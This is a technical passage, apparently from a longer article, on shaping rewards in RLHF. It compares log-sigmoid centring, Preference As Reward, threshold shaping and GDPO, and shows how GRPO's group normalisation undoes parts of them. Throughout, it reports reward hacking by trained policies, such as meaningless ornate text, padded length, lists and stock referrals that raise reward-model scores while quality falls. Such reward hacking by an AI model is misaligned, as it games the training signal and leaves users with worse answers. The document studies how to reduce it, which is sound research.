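Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two responses, one that 99% of readers would prefer to the reference and one that 99.9% would. Their scores differ by $\log 999-\log 99$, or 2.3. With $\beta=1$, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second response relative to the first by about 10, while LSC multiplies them by $0.999/0.99$, or 1.01. At $\beta=0.05$, the factors would be about $10^{20}$ and 1.2. A learned reward model probably can't tell two such responses apart, and if the reference is already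 good, a reader would hardly notice the difference.

LSC has much less effect on the rewards of poor responses. Going from a 1% to a 10% preference multiplies the odds by 11 with raw scores and by 10 with LSC, again at $\beta=1$. The policy therefore gains more from improving its bad responses than from improving its good ones.

Unlike group centring, LSC also distinguishes an excellent group from an ordinary one. With a reference reward of 3.0, LSC leaves a gap of 0.39 between the best and worst letters in the group scoring 3.1, 2.9, 2.8 and 2.4, but only 0.016 in the group scoring 7.1, 6.9, 6.8 and 6.4. The worst of four excellent letters therefore gets almost no penalty, provided that no later step rescales the rewards.

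### Choosing the reference

The reference reward should correspond to a good response that the policy can produce and the reward model can still score meaningfully. If it is too low, the reward flattens before the policy has learned much. If it is too high, nearly all responses fall on the straight part of the curve, and LSC does little more than subtract a constant.

For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations on "I can't answer that", since a refusal is harmless. No stock reply is helpful for every prompt, so for helpfulness they used the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt. They sampled 64 responses per prompt and used these to train one model to predict the mean score for a prompt and another to predict the standard deviation. If scores are normally distributed, the 85th percentile is about 1.04 standard deviations above the mean.

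### The experiments with PaLM 2

Wang and colleagues tested LSC with PPO on Anthropic's dialogue data, which has 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. They used half of each set to train a reward model with 220 million parameters and took prompts from the other half. The policy was PaLM-2-XXS, a small version of Google's PaLM 2.

They trained policies with several KL coefficients and compared LSC with raw scores at similar KL divergences from the starting model. Comparing them at the same coefficient would have been misleading, because LSC shrinks the rewards, which makes the KL penalty relatively stronger. On helpfulness, the coefficients ran from about 0.09 to 0.29 for raw scores and from 0.02 to 0.14 for LSC.

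Two models not used in training evaluated the results. A larger reward model counted a response as a win if it scored above the 85th percentile of the starting model's responses on helpfulness, or the 95th on harmlessness. A medium-sized PaLM 2 model chose between the trained model's response and one from the starting model. LSC had the higher win rate under both evaluations at every level of KL divergence.

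The larger reward model was trained on the same annotators' choices as the small one, so it may share some of the small one's biases. Other results make it less likely that LSC's advantage was limited to these judges. At similar KL divergences, LSC produced fewer very low and fewer very high scores than training on raw scores. Policies trained on raw scores for helpfulness also learned to format answers as lists, and those trained for harmlessness learned to tell people to consult a doctor, therapist or lawyer. Both were much less common with LSC.

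### Neither half works alone

Log-sigmoid centring (LSC) subtracts a reference reward and then applies a log-sigmoid function. Wang and colleagues tested each step separately on the helpfulness task. Subtracting the reference reward alone did not change the results, as expected, because the reference reward is a constant that cancels out of the optimal policy.

Applying the log-sigmoid to uncentred scores did worse than using raw scores. Leaving the scores uncentred amounts to using a reference reward of 0 on every prompt, and a score of 0 has no fixed meaning. If limericks score around 3 and legal advice around 1, the slope is about 0.05 for limericks and 0.27 for legal advice. The same improvement in score would then raise the reward about six times as much for legal advice, though this difference has nothing to do with quality.

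### PAR

LSC was an early result with a small policy, and later work reached a less favourable view of it. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, which they have since revised, propose using the predicted preference itself, without the logarithm. They call this Preference As Reward (PAR):

$$r_{\text{PAR}}=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r-r^{\text{ref}}_m\big),$$

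where the $M$ reference rewards are the scores of responses from the starting model. According to the reward model, this is the response's chance of beating the starting model's answer. They use ten references by default, but a single one gave similar training curves. With no reference at all, results were much worse, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding about the uncentred log-sigmoid.

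Fu and colleagues derive the method from two principles. Rewards should be bounded, because very high scores often stop reflecting quality and are hard for a critic to predict. They should also rise quickly at first and then level off. The sigmoid is steepest when a response is about as good as the references, as a policy's responses are at the start of training.

| Score minus reference | LSC | Slope of LSC | PAR, one reference | Slope of PAR |
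|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | −6.00 | 1.00 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| −3 | −3.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| −1 | −1.31 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 0 | −0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | −0.31 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 3 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The two curves have almost the same slope well above the reference. They differ mainly below it, where LSC falls without limit and PAR flattens out near zero. PAR therefore barely raises the reward when a terrible response gets slightly better. This may matter little when the policy already writes reasonable text, but it could slow learning on prompts where most of its responses are much worse than the reference.

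### Clipping, min-max and running normalisation

Fu and colleagues compared PAR and LSC with three simpler methods. These use running statistics, which the algorithm updates as training proceeds and applies to all prompts alike:

- Running normalisation subtracts the running mean $\mu$ from each score and divides by the running standard deviation $s$.
- Clipping replaces scores below $\mu-s$ with $\mu-s$ and scores above $\mu+s$ with $\mu+s$.
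- Min-max scaling is $(r-r_{\min})/(r_{\max}-r_{\min})$, which puts every score between 0 and 1.

The policy was Gemma2-2B, Google's 2-billion-parameter model, and the prompts came from UltraFeedback, a collection of instructions and rated answers. Each policy was trained with PPO for one pass through the data. DeepSeek-V3 then compared its responses with the starting model's on AlpacaEval and graded them on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations marked out of 10. The comparison also includes WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models instead of transforming the scores.

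| Reward | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval, plain (%) | Length relative to start | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0 | 50.0 | 1.0 | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.93 |
| Running normalisation | 0.03 | 0.1 | 3.5 | 1.51 |
| Clipping | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.4 | 1.26 |
| LSC | 47.6 | 53.8 | 1.7 | 4.82 |
| WARM | 60.7 | 63.2 | 1.2 | 4.73 |
| Min-max | 67.0 | 70.9 | 1.3 | 4.88 |
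| PAR | 70.8 | 75.4 | 1.3 | 5.06 |

A win rate near zero means training ruined the model. One policy trained on raw scores was asked for slides about chip design in aerospace and wrote a string of ornate, meaningless technical phrases. Another was asked to compare the price of a Caribbean trip with one to Las Vegas, and it praised the Caribbean's beaches at length but gave no prices.

Running normalisation and min-max scaling both subtract one shared number and divide by another. Once the statistics settle, neither changes the relative size of the gaps between scores, so it is surprising that one failed completely and the other came close to PAR. The size of the divisor may explain much of the difference. The range of 10,000 normally distributed scores is typically almost eight standard deviations, so min-max scaling would make the rewards about eight times smaller than running normalisation,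 and the KL penalty about eight times as strong relative to the reward. A reward-hacking response with a record score also raises the maximum, which shrinks all later rewards further.

Fu and colleagues' other runs partly support this explanation. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 on raw scores improved the win rate. However, PAR had a higher win rate than that run even though the two reached similar reward-model scores, so the curve seems to do more than strengthen the KL penalty.

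Clipping failed even though it limits every reward, likely because its limits move with the scores. If scores average 3 with a standard deviation of 1, clipping gives no extra reward for scores above 4. But if the policy raises its average to 5, the limit rises to 6, so the policy can always gain from a higher score. A fixed ceiling avoids this problem, and Fu and colleagues found that lower fixed ceilings reduced reward hacking.

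### How long the protection lasts

PAR's reward predicts the win rate against the starting model, so one can check it against a judge's verdicts. Across the reward transformations, the predicted preference followed DeepSeek-V3's verdicts up to about 0.8. Beyond that, the actual win rate fell even though the reward model predicted further improvement.

With one reference, a preference of 0.8 corresponds to a score 1.4 above the reference score. PAR's slope there is 0.16, about two thirds of its maximum, so the reward still pushes the policy into the unreliable range, though less strongly than near the reference score. In a second pass through the data, the win rates of min-max scaling and WARM declined, while PAR's stayed high. The revised paper describes PAR as delaying reward hacking and giving developers more time to stop training, which fits the shape of the curve better than a claim of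 full protection would.

The benefit also varied with the policy. When Fu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with PPO on raw scores from Anthropic's dialogue data, reward hacking set in after about 1,600 steps, and both the score and the win rate collapsed after about 2,500. Training with PAR was steady, but PAR made little difference for Qwen3-4B-Base. Fu and colleagues suggest that this model's earlier training in reasoning made it less sensitive to the reward transformation, but they did not test this.

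### The critic

PPO's critic is trained to minimise the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that responses later receive, so a very large reward has a very large effect on its training. If the critic's predictions become erratic, so do the advantages, and the policy's updates then have little to do with response quality. Fu and colleagues found that the critic's loss was smaller and steadier with PAR than with raw scores.

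A critic's loss can shrink without its predictions improving. Dividing every reward by 100 would divide the squared loss by 10,000 but leave the critic's relative accuracy unchanged. It matters more whether a few extreme responses dominate the loss. For example, with a reference reward of 2.5, three good letters scored 2.2, 2.1 and 2.0, and the letter that stopped mid-sentence scored −6.

| | Three good letters | Broken letter | Broken letter's squared error, as a multiple of the best letter's |
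|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 2.20, 2.10, 2.00 | −6.00 | 6,600 |
| LSC | −0.85, −0.91, −0.97 | −8.50 | 16,000 |
| PAR, one reference | 0.43, 0.40, 0.38 | 0.0002 | 280 |

The last column assumes that the critic predicts the average of the three good letters. LSC doesn't help here because it leaves the broken letter's reward very low and compresses the differences between the good letters' rewards. PAR limits the damage such a letter can do to the critic.

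Fu and colleagues also derive a bound on the variance of the total reward that the critic has to predict. If every token's reward lies between −1 and 1, this variance is at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The bound is infinite when $\gamma=1$. Without discounting or a KL penalty, PAR's range gives a more useful limit, because the total is just the final reward, which lies between 0 and 1 and so has a variance of at most 0.25.

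Training on raw scores was unstable for some models under A2C, a relative of PPO that has a critic but does not clip its policy updates. Gemma2-2B first showed reward hacking, as its score rose from about 4.5 to 5.5 while its win rate fell. Its score then dropped to about 1.7, and its win rate eventually reached 0.40. With PAR, its win rate stayed near 0.74. For the 9-billion-parameter Gemma2, the win rate with raw scores fell from around 0.5 to zero, and PAR prevented this too. Llama-3.1-8B was stable with either reward.

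In the second stage of the Gemma2-2B run, the policy was no longer raising its score, so this stage was not reward hacking. It looks more like a failure of optimisation, which an unstable critic could cause. But these runs changed the policy's reward and the critic's targets together. Giving the critic a loss that is less sensitive to extreme values, while leaving the rewards unchanged, could separate the two effects.

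### Does LSC prevent reward hacking?

Wang and colleagues concluded that LSC reduces reward hacking, while Fu and colleagues list it among the methods that failed to, because its score kept rising as its win rate fell. The papers' results are closer than their conclusions, since LSC did far better than raw scores in both. In Fu and colleagues' test, the model trained with LSC ended near the starting model on AlpacaEval and above it on MT-Bench, while training on raw scores ruined the model.

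The missing lower bound does not by itself let a policy drift without limit. About 15% of the starting model's responses score above the 85th percentile, and each of these has at least an even chance of being good. From this one can show that the KL divergence of the optimal LSC policy is at most

$$\log\frac{1}{0.15}+\frac{\log 2}{\beta},$$

or about 16 at $\beta=0.05$. The corresponding limit for PAR is $1/\beta$, or 20. Raw scores have no such general limit. If LSC's lack of a lower bound causes trouble, it is therefore more likely to do so during training, through the critic, than through the policy that training aims for.

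LSC's higher reference probably matters as well. Suppose the starting model's scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. LSC's reference is 1.04, while PAR's references are typical samples centred on 0. For a response scoring 3, a small further increase in score raises the reward by 0.12 times that increase with LSC and about 0.06 times with PAR. LSC therefore leaves roughly twice the incentive to raise an already high score.

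The comparisons also differ in design. Wang and colleagues compared policies at similar KL divergences, while Fu and colleagues' benchmark results compare them after one pass through the data. A method that moves the policy faster can look worse after one pass even if it is no worse at a given distance from the starting model. The length of training does not explain the disagreement, though. Wang and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps with batches of 32, or about 29 passes through the helpfulness prompts if each batch item was one response. The reward models, policies, prompts and judges also differed.

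A direct test would be to train a model using LSC with a lower reference, such as the starting model's median score, and compare it with a model trained using PAR at equal KL divergence. Wang and colleagues' results predate PAR, and Fu and colleagues report LSC only with the 85th percentile as the reference.

### Choosing the threshold by optimisation

LSC and PAR start from a curve and then choose a reference for it. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead ask which reward between 0 and some maximum $B$ would produce the policy with the highest average score, given the KL penalty.

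Training on raw scores does not always give the best result, because the penalty also preserves the starting model's tendencies. In the paper's example, a model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and a user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With $\beta=1$, training on those values raises the neutral answer's share to only 23%, for an average value to the user of 1.23, while training on rewards of 0 and 3 raises it to 69%, for an average of 1.69.

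They prove that the best bounded reward is a threshold. Every response above it gets $B$, and every response below it gets 0. The right threshold for a prompt equals the average score that the policy will reach after training on that very threshold. One can find it by sampling responses from the starting model and searching for the value $m$ at which

$$\sum_i w_i\,(r_i-m)=0,$$

where $w_i$ is $e^{B/\beta}$ for responses scoring at least $m$ and 1 for the rest.

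Suppose the starting model writes the four condolence letters scoring 3.1, 2.9, 2.8 and 2.4 equally often, with $B=1$ and $\beta=0.5$. The threshold is then 2.98, so only the first letter earns the reward. The optimal policy writes that letter 71% of the time and has an average score of 2.98, equal to the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 2.85 would reward the second letter too, but the average would fall to 2.95. Training on the raw scores would give an average of 2.91.

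The proof treats the learned score as the user's true utility. In the example, the first two letters differ by 0.2, which corresponds to a 55% preference, but the threshold turns this into a difference of 1.0 in reward. Like dividing by a group's standard deviation, it magnifies a small gap that may consist mostly of noise. The authors acknowledge that a hard threshold is too sensitive in practice, and they replace it with a smooth version,

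$$B\,\sigma\big(\alpha\,(r-m)\big).$$

With $B=1$ and $\alpha=1$, this is PAR with a different reference. PAR never enlarges a gap between rewards, because its slope is at most 0.25. The general version enlarges gaps near the threshold when $\alpha B > 4$, so a developer with a noisy reward model should be wary of a steep curve.

Wang and colleagues tested the method without training a policy. They steered the next-token probabilities of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct during generation, using two existing techniques, controlled decoding and ARGS. These are the average reward-model scores for Qwen3-8B on questions from Reddit:

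| Reward | Controlled decoding | ARGS |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.95 | 2.95 |
| Raw score | 3.10 | 3.26 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 2.65 | 3.15 |
| Min-max | 3.09 | 3.14 |
| Score capped at $B$ | 2.96 | 3.29 |
| Sigmoid around the mean score | 3.18 | 3.30 |
| Sigmoid around the computed threshold | 3.37 | 3.40 |

Using the threshold as the reference improved on using the mean by 0.10 and 0.19 points, so the location of the reference matters as well as the shape of the curve. Capping lost distinctions among the best responses because it gives every score above the cap the same value. Min-max scaling depended heavily on extreme values. If nine responses score between 2 and 3 and a tenth scores −6, the nine fall between 0.89 and 1 after scaling.

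These averages come from the same kind of score that guided the generation, so they cannot rule out reward hacking. As a check, GPT-4 compared the responses and rated the new method's at least as good as the alternatives' about 67% to 70% of the time. This is only weak evidence of better quality because it counts ties as successes. If a third of the comparisons were ties and the rest split evenly, the figure would still be 67%. Wang and colleagues left LSC and PAR out of the comparison because they regard both as training methods. They name GRPO as a possible future use of their own method.

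## What group normalisation does to a transformed or combined reward

GRPO centres and scales the rewards after LSC or PAR has transformed them, which undoes part of the transformation. Centring removes any shift common to all the rewards for a prompt, and scaling removes any common positive factor. With a single reward model, an increasing curve also preserves the order of the responses, so it can affect the advantages only by changing the relative sizes of the gaps between the rewards.

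Sometimes the transformation has no effect on the advantages. In a group of two, they are +1 and −1 whatever the transformation. It also makes no difference in larger groups when all but one of the scores are equal. Suppose three ordinary letters score 2.8 and a fourth scores 6.0 by exploiting a weakness in the reward model. With a reference reward of 2.8, PAR shrinks the gap from 3.2 to 0.46. Under centring alone, this reduces the fourth letter's advantage from +2.4 to +0.35. When the centred scores are also divided by the standard deviation, the advantage is +1.73 with or without PAR, so the transformation gives no protection.

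### A good group under LSC

Suppose four responses score 4.0, 4.5, 5.0 and 5.5 above their reference reward. According to the reward model, at least 98% of readers would prefer each of them to the reference.

| Score above reference | LSC | LSC, centred | LSC, after division | Raw score, after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | −0.0181 | −0.0082 | −1.53 | −1.34 |
| 4.5 | −0.0110 | −0.0010 | −0.20 | −0.45 |
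| 5.0 | −0.0067 | +0.0033 | +0.62 | +0.45 |
| 5.5 | −0.0041 | +0.0059 | +1.11 | +1.34 |

LSC shrinks the rewards' standard deviation from 0.56 to 0.0053, as intended for responses that are already good. Group scaling then multiplies the centred rewards by about 190, which raises the standard deviation to 1 and makes the KL penalty about 190 times weaker relative to the reward than LSC's derivation assumes.

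Even better responses would get almost the same advantages. Far above the reference, $\log\sigma(z)$ is very close to $-e^{-z}$, so raising all four scores by 10 multiplies every LSC reward by about $e^{-10}$. The division cancels that factor, and the advantages become −1.53, −0.19, +0.62 and +1.11. (In practice, the small constant that implementations add to the standard deviation would eventually shrink them.)

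After normalisation, LSC still penalises the worst response more heavily than raw scores do, and the effect is stronger in larger groups. If eight responses score from 4.0 to 7.5 above the reference in steps of 0.5, the worst gets an advantage of −2.17 with LSC and −1.53 with raw scores. The penalty also depends on how accurately the reward model scores that response. In the group of four, LSC's slope is 4.4 times as steep at the worst score (4.0) as at the best (5.5), so a small error in the worst score changes its reward 4.4 times as much as the same error in the best score would.

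### The priority between prompts

LSC is also meant to focus training on prompts where the policy does badly. Suppose a second prompt has four responses that score 5.5, 5.0, 4.5 and 4.0 below their reference. The table gives the advantages of the worst and best responses to each prompt.

| | Good prompt | Poor prompt |
|---|---|---|
| LSC, centred only | −0.008 and +0.006 | −0.74 and +0.74 |
| LSC, one divisor for both prompts | −0.021 and +0.015 | −1.90 and +1.89 |
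| LSC, divided by each group's standard deviation | −1.53 and +1.11 | −1.34 and +1.34 |

With centring alone, the poor prompt's advantages are typically about 100 times as large as the good prompt's. Dividing both groups by the same number, here the standard deviation of all eight centred rewards, keeps that ratio. Dividing each group by its own standard deviation gives the two prompts equal weight, as it would with raw scores.

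Because PAR's curve also flattens far below the reference, its rewards have a standard deviation of 0.0053 for both prompts. With centring alone, the policy would learn very little from either. Group scaling restores the advantages for both prompts to full size, which helps where responses are terrible but removes the limit PAR puts on learning where they are excellent.

These figures are derived from the formulas. Wang and colleagues tested LSC with PPO, and Fu and colleagues did the same, so neither group's experiments show how it behaves under GRPO. There is support for the derivation in work on a different adjustment to the reward. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, want a policy to succeed at least once in $k$ attempts. For right-or-wrong rewards, they prove that ordinary training with a KL penalty has the same optimal policy if one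 multiplies the rewards for each prompt by

$$k\,(1-p^*)^{k-1},$$

where $p^*$ is the success rate of that optimal policy. With $k=4$, the multiplier is about 2 for a hard prompt with $p^*=0.2$ and 0.004 for an easy one with $p^*=0.9$. Their appendix on GRPO shows that the division cancels this multiplier completely, because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

According to the same appendix, the division alters non-linear transformations but does not generally cancel them. This is consistent with the worked group, where LSC still changed the spacing. Far above the reference, however, a change in the group's overall level acts almost exactly like a multiplier, which the division cancels, so LSC's priority between prompts disappears.

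Matrenok and colleagues also used GRPO with the division to train a 4-billion-parameter model to write code. They rewarded each program according to the share of the starting model's programs that it matched or beat. One version used the share itself, and others applied a curve to it. The curved versions improved slightly less on a single attempt but did better when the evaluation allowed many attempts. Changing the spacing between rewards can therefore affect training even after group scaling, although these rewards came from test cases rather than a learned model.

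At the start of training, their transformed rewards have about the same mean and standard deviation on every prompt, so dividing by the standard deviation does not change the prompts' relative weights. This would also hold for LSC if the reference is a percentile of the starting model's scores and those scores are about equally spread on every prompt. LSC begins to weight prompts differently once the policy has improved more on some than on others, and from then on the division removes that difference.

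Matrenok and colleagues suggest applying the multiplier after the division, or centring without dividing. A third option is to keep the rewards unchanged and adjust the KL coefficient for each prompt. LSC has no single multiplier, but a developer could weight each group by the average predicted share of readers who would still prefer the reference. That weight is 0.01 for the good prompt and 0.99 for the poor one, which would restore a ratio of about 100. Centring without dividing has much the same effect and takes one less step.

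### PAR under GRPO

Fu and colleagues tested PAR under GRPO with division by each group's standard deviation. They trained four policies on the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dialogue data, once with raw scores and once with PAR. They then used GPT-5-nano to compare the trained policies' responses with the starting model's on 256 test prompts.

PAR helped most with Llama-3.1-8B. Between about 1,700 and 4,200 steps, the win rate with raw scores fell from 0.68 to 0.52 while the reward-model score kept rising. Training with PAR led to the same kind of reward hacking, but it was milder, and the win rate ended near 0.62. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the final win rate was slightly higher with raw scores (0.84) than with PAR (0.81). With either reward, training was stable for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma2, while the 9-billion-parameter version showed mild reward hacking late in training.

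A win rate measured on 256 prompts has a standard error of two to three percentage points, so the three-point difference for Qwen could easily be chance. The ten-point difference for Llama is harder to dismiss. The judge also adds uncertainty. When two authors labelled 200 comparisons from a PPO run, each agreed with GPT-5-nano about 75% of the time, although the overall win rates were within three points of each other.

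PAR helped more under PPO, where Llama's win rate collapsed with raw scores but stayed above 0.6 with PAR. Final win rates with PAR were similar under both algorithms, and the gain was smaller under GRPO largely because training on raw scores failed less badly. Fu and colleagues attribute this difference to PPO's critic, which PAR stabilises. GRPO has no critic.

The cancelled scale is a second possible cause. PAR should weaken the push for higher scores as the policy improves, but group scaling restores that push to full size. This could be why Llama kept raising its score while quality fell, even with PAR. The paper's version of PPO also normalises advantages, but across a batch rather than within a group, so it can preserve the smaller gaps that PAR leaves on good prompts. Switching from PPO to GRPO therefore both removed the critic and changed the normalisation. The learning rates also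 differed, and for Llama the policy's was ten times higher under GRPO.

Four GRPO runs, all without a critic, could separate the two explanations. Two would use raw scores and two would use PAR, with and without the division in each case. If PAR's gain over raw scores were larger without the division, then the division's removal of reward scale would explain part of the difference between the algorithms. If the gain stayed the same, the critic would be the likelier cause. The runs without the division would need a constant multiplier so that their typical updates were about as large as the others', and the runs should be compared at equal KL divergence from the starting model. Otherwise PAR could appear to help only because its smaller rewards move the policy less.

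### Adding transformed rewards

Developers often want a response to have several qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and train a reward model for each. They usually add the scores, perhaps with weights, so a very high score on one quality can make up for a poor score on another.

Wang and colleagues derive a different sum from the probability that a response is good in every respect. They assume that, for a given prompt and response, the judgement on one quality is independent of the judgements on the others. The probabilities then multiply and their logarithms add, so the reward is

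$$u(x,y)=\sum_{k}\log\sigma\big(r_k(x,y)-r_k^{\text{ref}}(x)\big).$$

The sum of LSC rewards therefore acts as a logical AND. The paper's example compares two responses on two qualities. Readers would prefer one response to the reference 90% of the time on each quality. They would prefer the other to the reference 45% of the time on the first quality and 99% on the second.

| | First quality | Second quality | Sum of raw scores above reference | Probability of being good on both |
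|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced response | 90% | 90% | 4.39 | 0.81 |
| Lopsided response | 45% | 99% | 4.39 | 0.45 |

The raw sums are equal, so training on them doesn't change the odds between the two responses. With $\beta=1$, training on the LSC sum multiplies the odds of the balanced response over the other by 0.81/0.45, or about 1.8.

The independence assumption can fail when reward models measure similar qualities. If one scores warmth and another scores kindness, a letter with a 60% chance of passing each may have nearly a 60% chance of passing both. The sum would correspond to only a 36% chance, in effect counting the same quality twice.

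Wang and colleagues tested the LSC sum against weighted sums of raw scores on Anthropic's dialogue data. They tried nine weights and reported the best. A response counted as a win only if a larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The LSC sum won more often with PPO, especially far from the starting model, where the raw sum's win rate declined. Its policies also had more balanced scores on the two qualities. The LSC sum uses the reference rewards, rather than weights, to set priorities. For instance, raising the reference for helpfulness makes that reward level off later, so training improves helpfulness for longer.

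They also tested best-of-$k$ sampling, which draws up to 191 responses from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest reward. The LSC sum still beat the raw sum. This result is particularly relevant to GRPO because best-of-$k$ sampling uses only the order of the rewards, so the LSC sum must have ranked the responses differently from the raw sum. Applying LSC to a single reward model would not change which response is kept.

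Group scaling cannot undo a change in how responses are ranked. If a group consists of the balanced and lopsided responses, raw sums give both an advantage of zero, while LSC sums give the balanced response +1 and the lopsided one −1. The AND effect should therefore remain in GRPO, even though the priority between prompts does not. Dividing by the group's standard deviation does exaggerate the gap between the two responses, since their centred advantages are only +0.30 and −0.30 before the division.

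### Small terms beside a saturated reward

Group scaling can also give a minor reward component far more influence than its coefficient suggests, as happened with a small auxiliary reward in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*. When the main reward is the same for the whole group, the division cancels the auxiliary reward's coefficient. Varying that coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 made no clear difference. The largest advantages had magnitudes between 7 and 9, and the agents ended with success rates of 0% or 1%. The paper concludes that bounding the reward does not prevent this, because group normalisation does not preserve the bound.

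Learned scores are rarely identical, but LSC and PAR make them nearly identical on good prompts. In the worked group, LSC leaves a standard deviation of 0.0053. If the developer then adds a length penalty that is unrelated to quality and has a standard deviation of 0.02 within the group, the penalty accounts for 93% of the variance in the combined reward. It would account for only 0.1% if added to the raw scores. It may be reasonable for length to decide between responses that are all excellent. With centring alone, it would do so weakly, through advantages of about 0.02. Group scaling raises these advantages to about 1, so training pushes the policy as hard to shorten excellent answers as to improve bad ones.

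### Normalising each reward first

GDPO, the method Liu and colleagues propose, prevents one reward from drowning out another by normalising each separately before adding them:

$$A_i=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i}-\mathrm{mean}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}{\mathrm{std}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}.$$

It then subtracts the batch mean from these sums and divides by the batch standard deviation, so that their scale does not grow with the number of rewards.

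The argument for GDPO starts with an example of two responses scored by two pass-or-fail rewards. If one response fails both checks, GRPO gives the pair advantages of −1 and +1 whether the other response passes one check or both. Before the batch step, GDPO gives −1 and +1 if the other response passes one check and −2 and +2 if it passes both, so a response that passes more checks is reinforced more strongly.

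In another of the paper's examples, three responses get 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, so every total is 1 and GRPO gives no signal. With equal weights, GDPO gives no signal either, because the two normalised rewards are exact opposites and cancel. This contradicts the paper's claim that GDPO's advantages would not be zero.

Liu and colleagues found that GDPO outperformed GRPO in most of their tests. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to call software tools averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. Another model of that size, trained to solve maths problems within a length limit, scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO on a set of competition problems. All the rewards came from rules or test cases, so variation in a component within a group usually reflected a real difference between responses.

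Reward models don't guarantee this. Suppose four condolence letters differ in helpfulness but are equally harmless, and the small differences in their harmlessness scores are noise. The LSC column uses a reference reward of 2 for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Letter | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Raw sum, then normalised | Each normalised, then added (GDPO) | LSC sum, centred only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
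| First | 3.0 | 5.00 | +1.34 | 0 | +0.80 |
| Second | 2.0 | 5.01 | +0.45 | 0 | +0.42 |
| Third | 1.0 | 5.03 | −0.44 | +0.89 | −0.20 |
| Fourth | 0.0 | 5.02 | −1.35 | −0.89 | −1.02 |

GDPO scales up harmlessness gaps of a few hundredths so that they count as much as helpfulness gaps of several points. The third letter gets the highest advantage, although it is less helpful than the first two and no less harmful. GDPO's batch step cannot correct this, because it applies the same shift and divisor to every response.

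Applying LSC to each reward before GDPO would not help either. The balanced response scores higher than the lopsided one on the first quality and lower on the second. Normalising each reward separately gives the balanced response +1 and −1 and the lopsided one −1 and +1, so both total zero, and the balanced response loses the higher total it had when the LSC rewards were simply summed.

Changing the weights in the sum is an unreliable way to set priorities. When Liu and colleagues halved the weight of their length reward, it barely changed how often answers ran over the limit. Giving the length reward only to correct answers, which is a strict form of AND, worked better. With a learned score, a developer could reward brevity only when a response scores above its reference reward. Unlike the LSC sum, this rule has a jump at the cut-off, so noise in scores near it would switch the extra reward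 on or off at random.

Components in unrelated units, such as a judge's grade from 1 to 10 and a pass-or-fail check, may still need rescaling. The developer can divide each component by a fixed number, such as its typical within-group standard deviation across many prompts, before adding them. If harmlessness scores typically have a standard deviation of 1 within a group, the letters' gap of 0.03 stays at 0.03. LSC rewards don't need this step because each is already the logarithm of a predicted preference rate.
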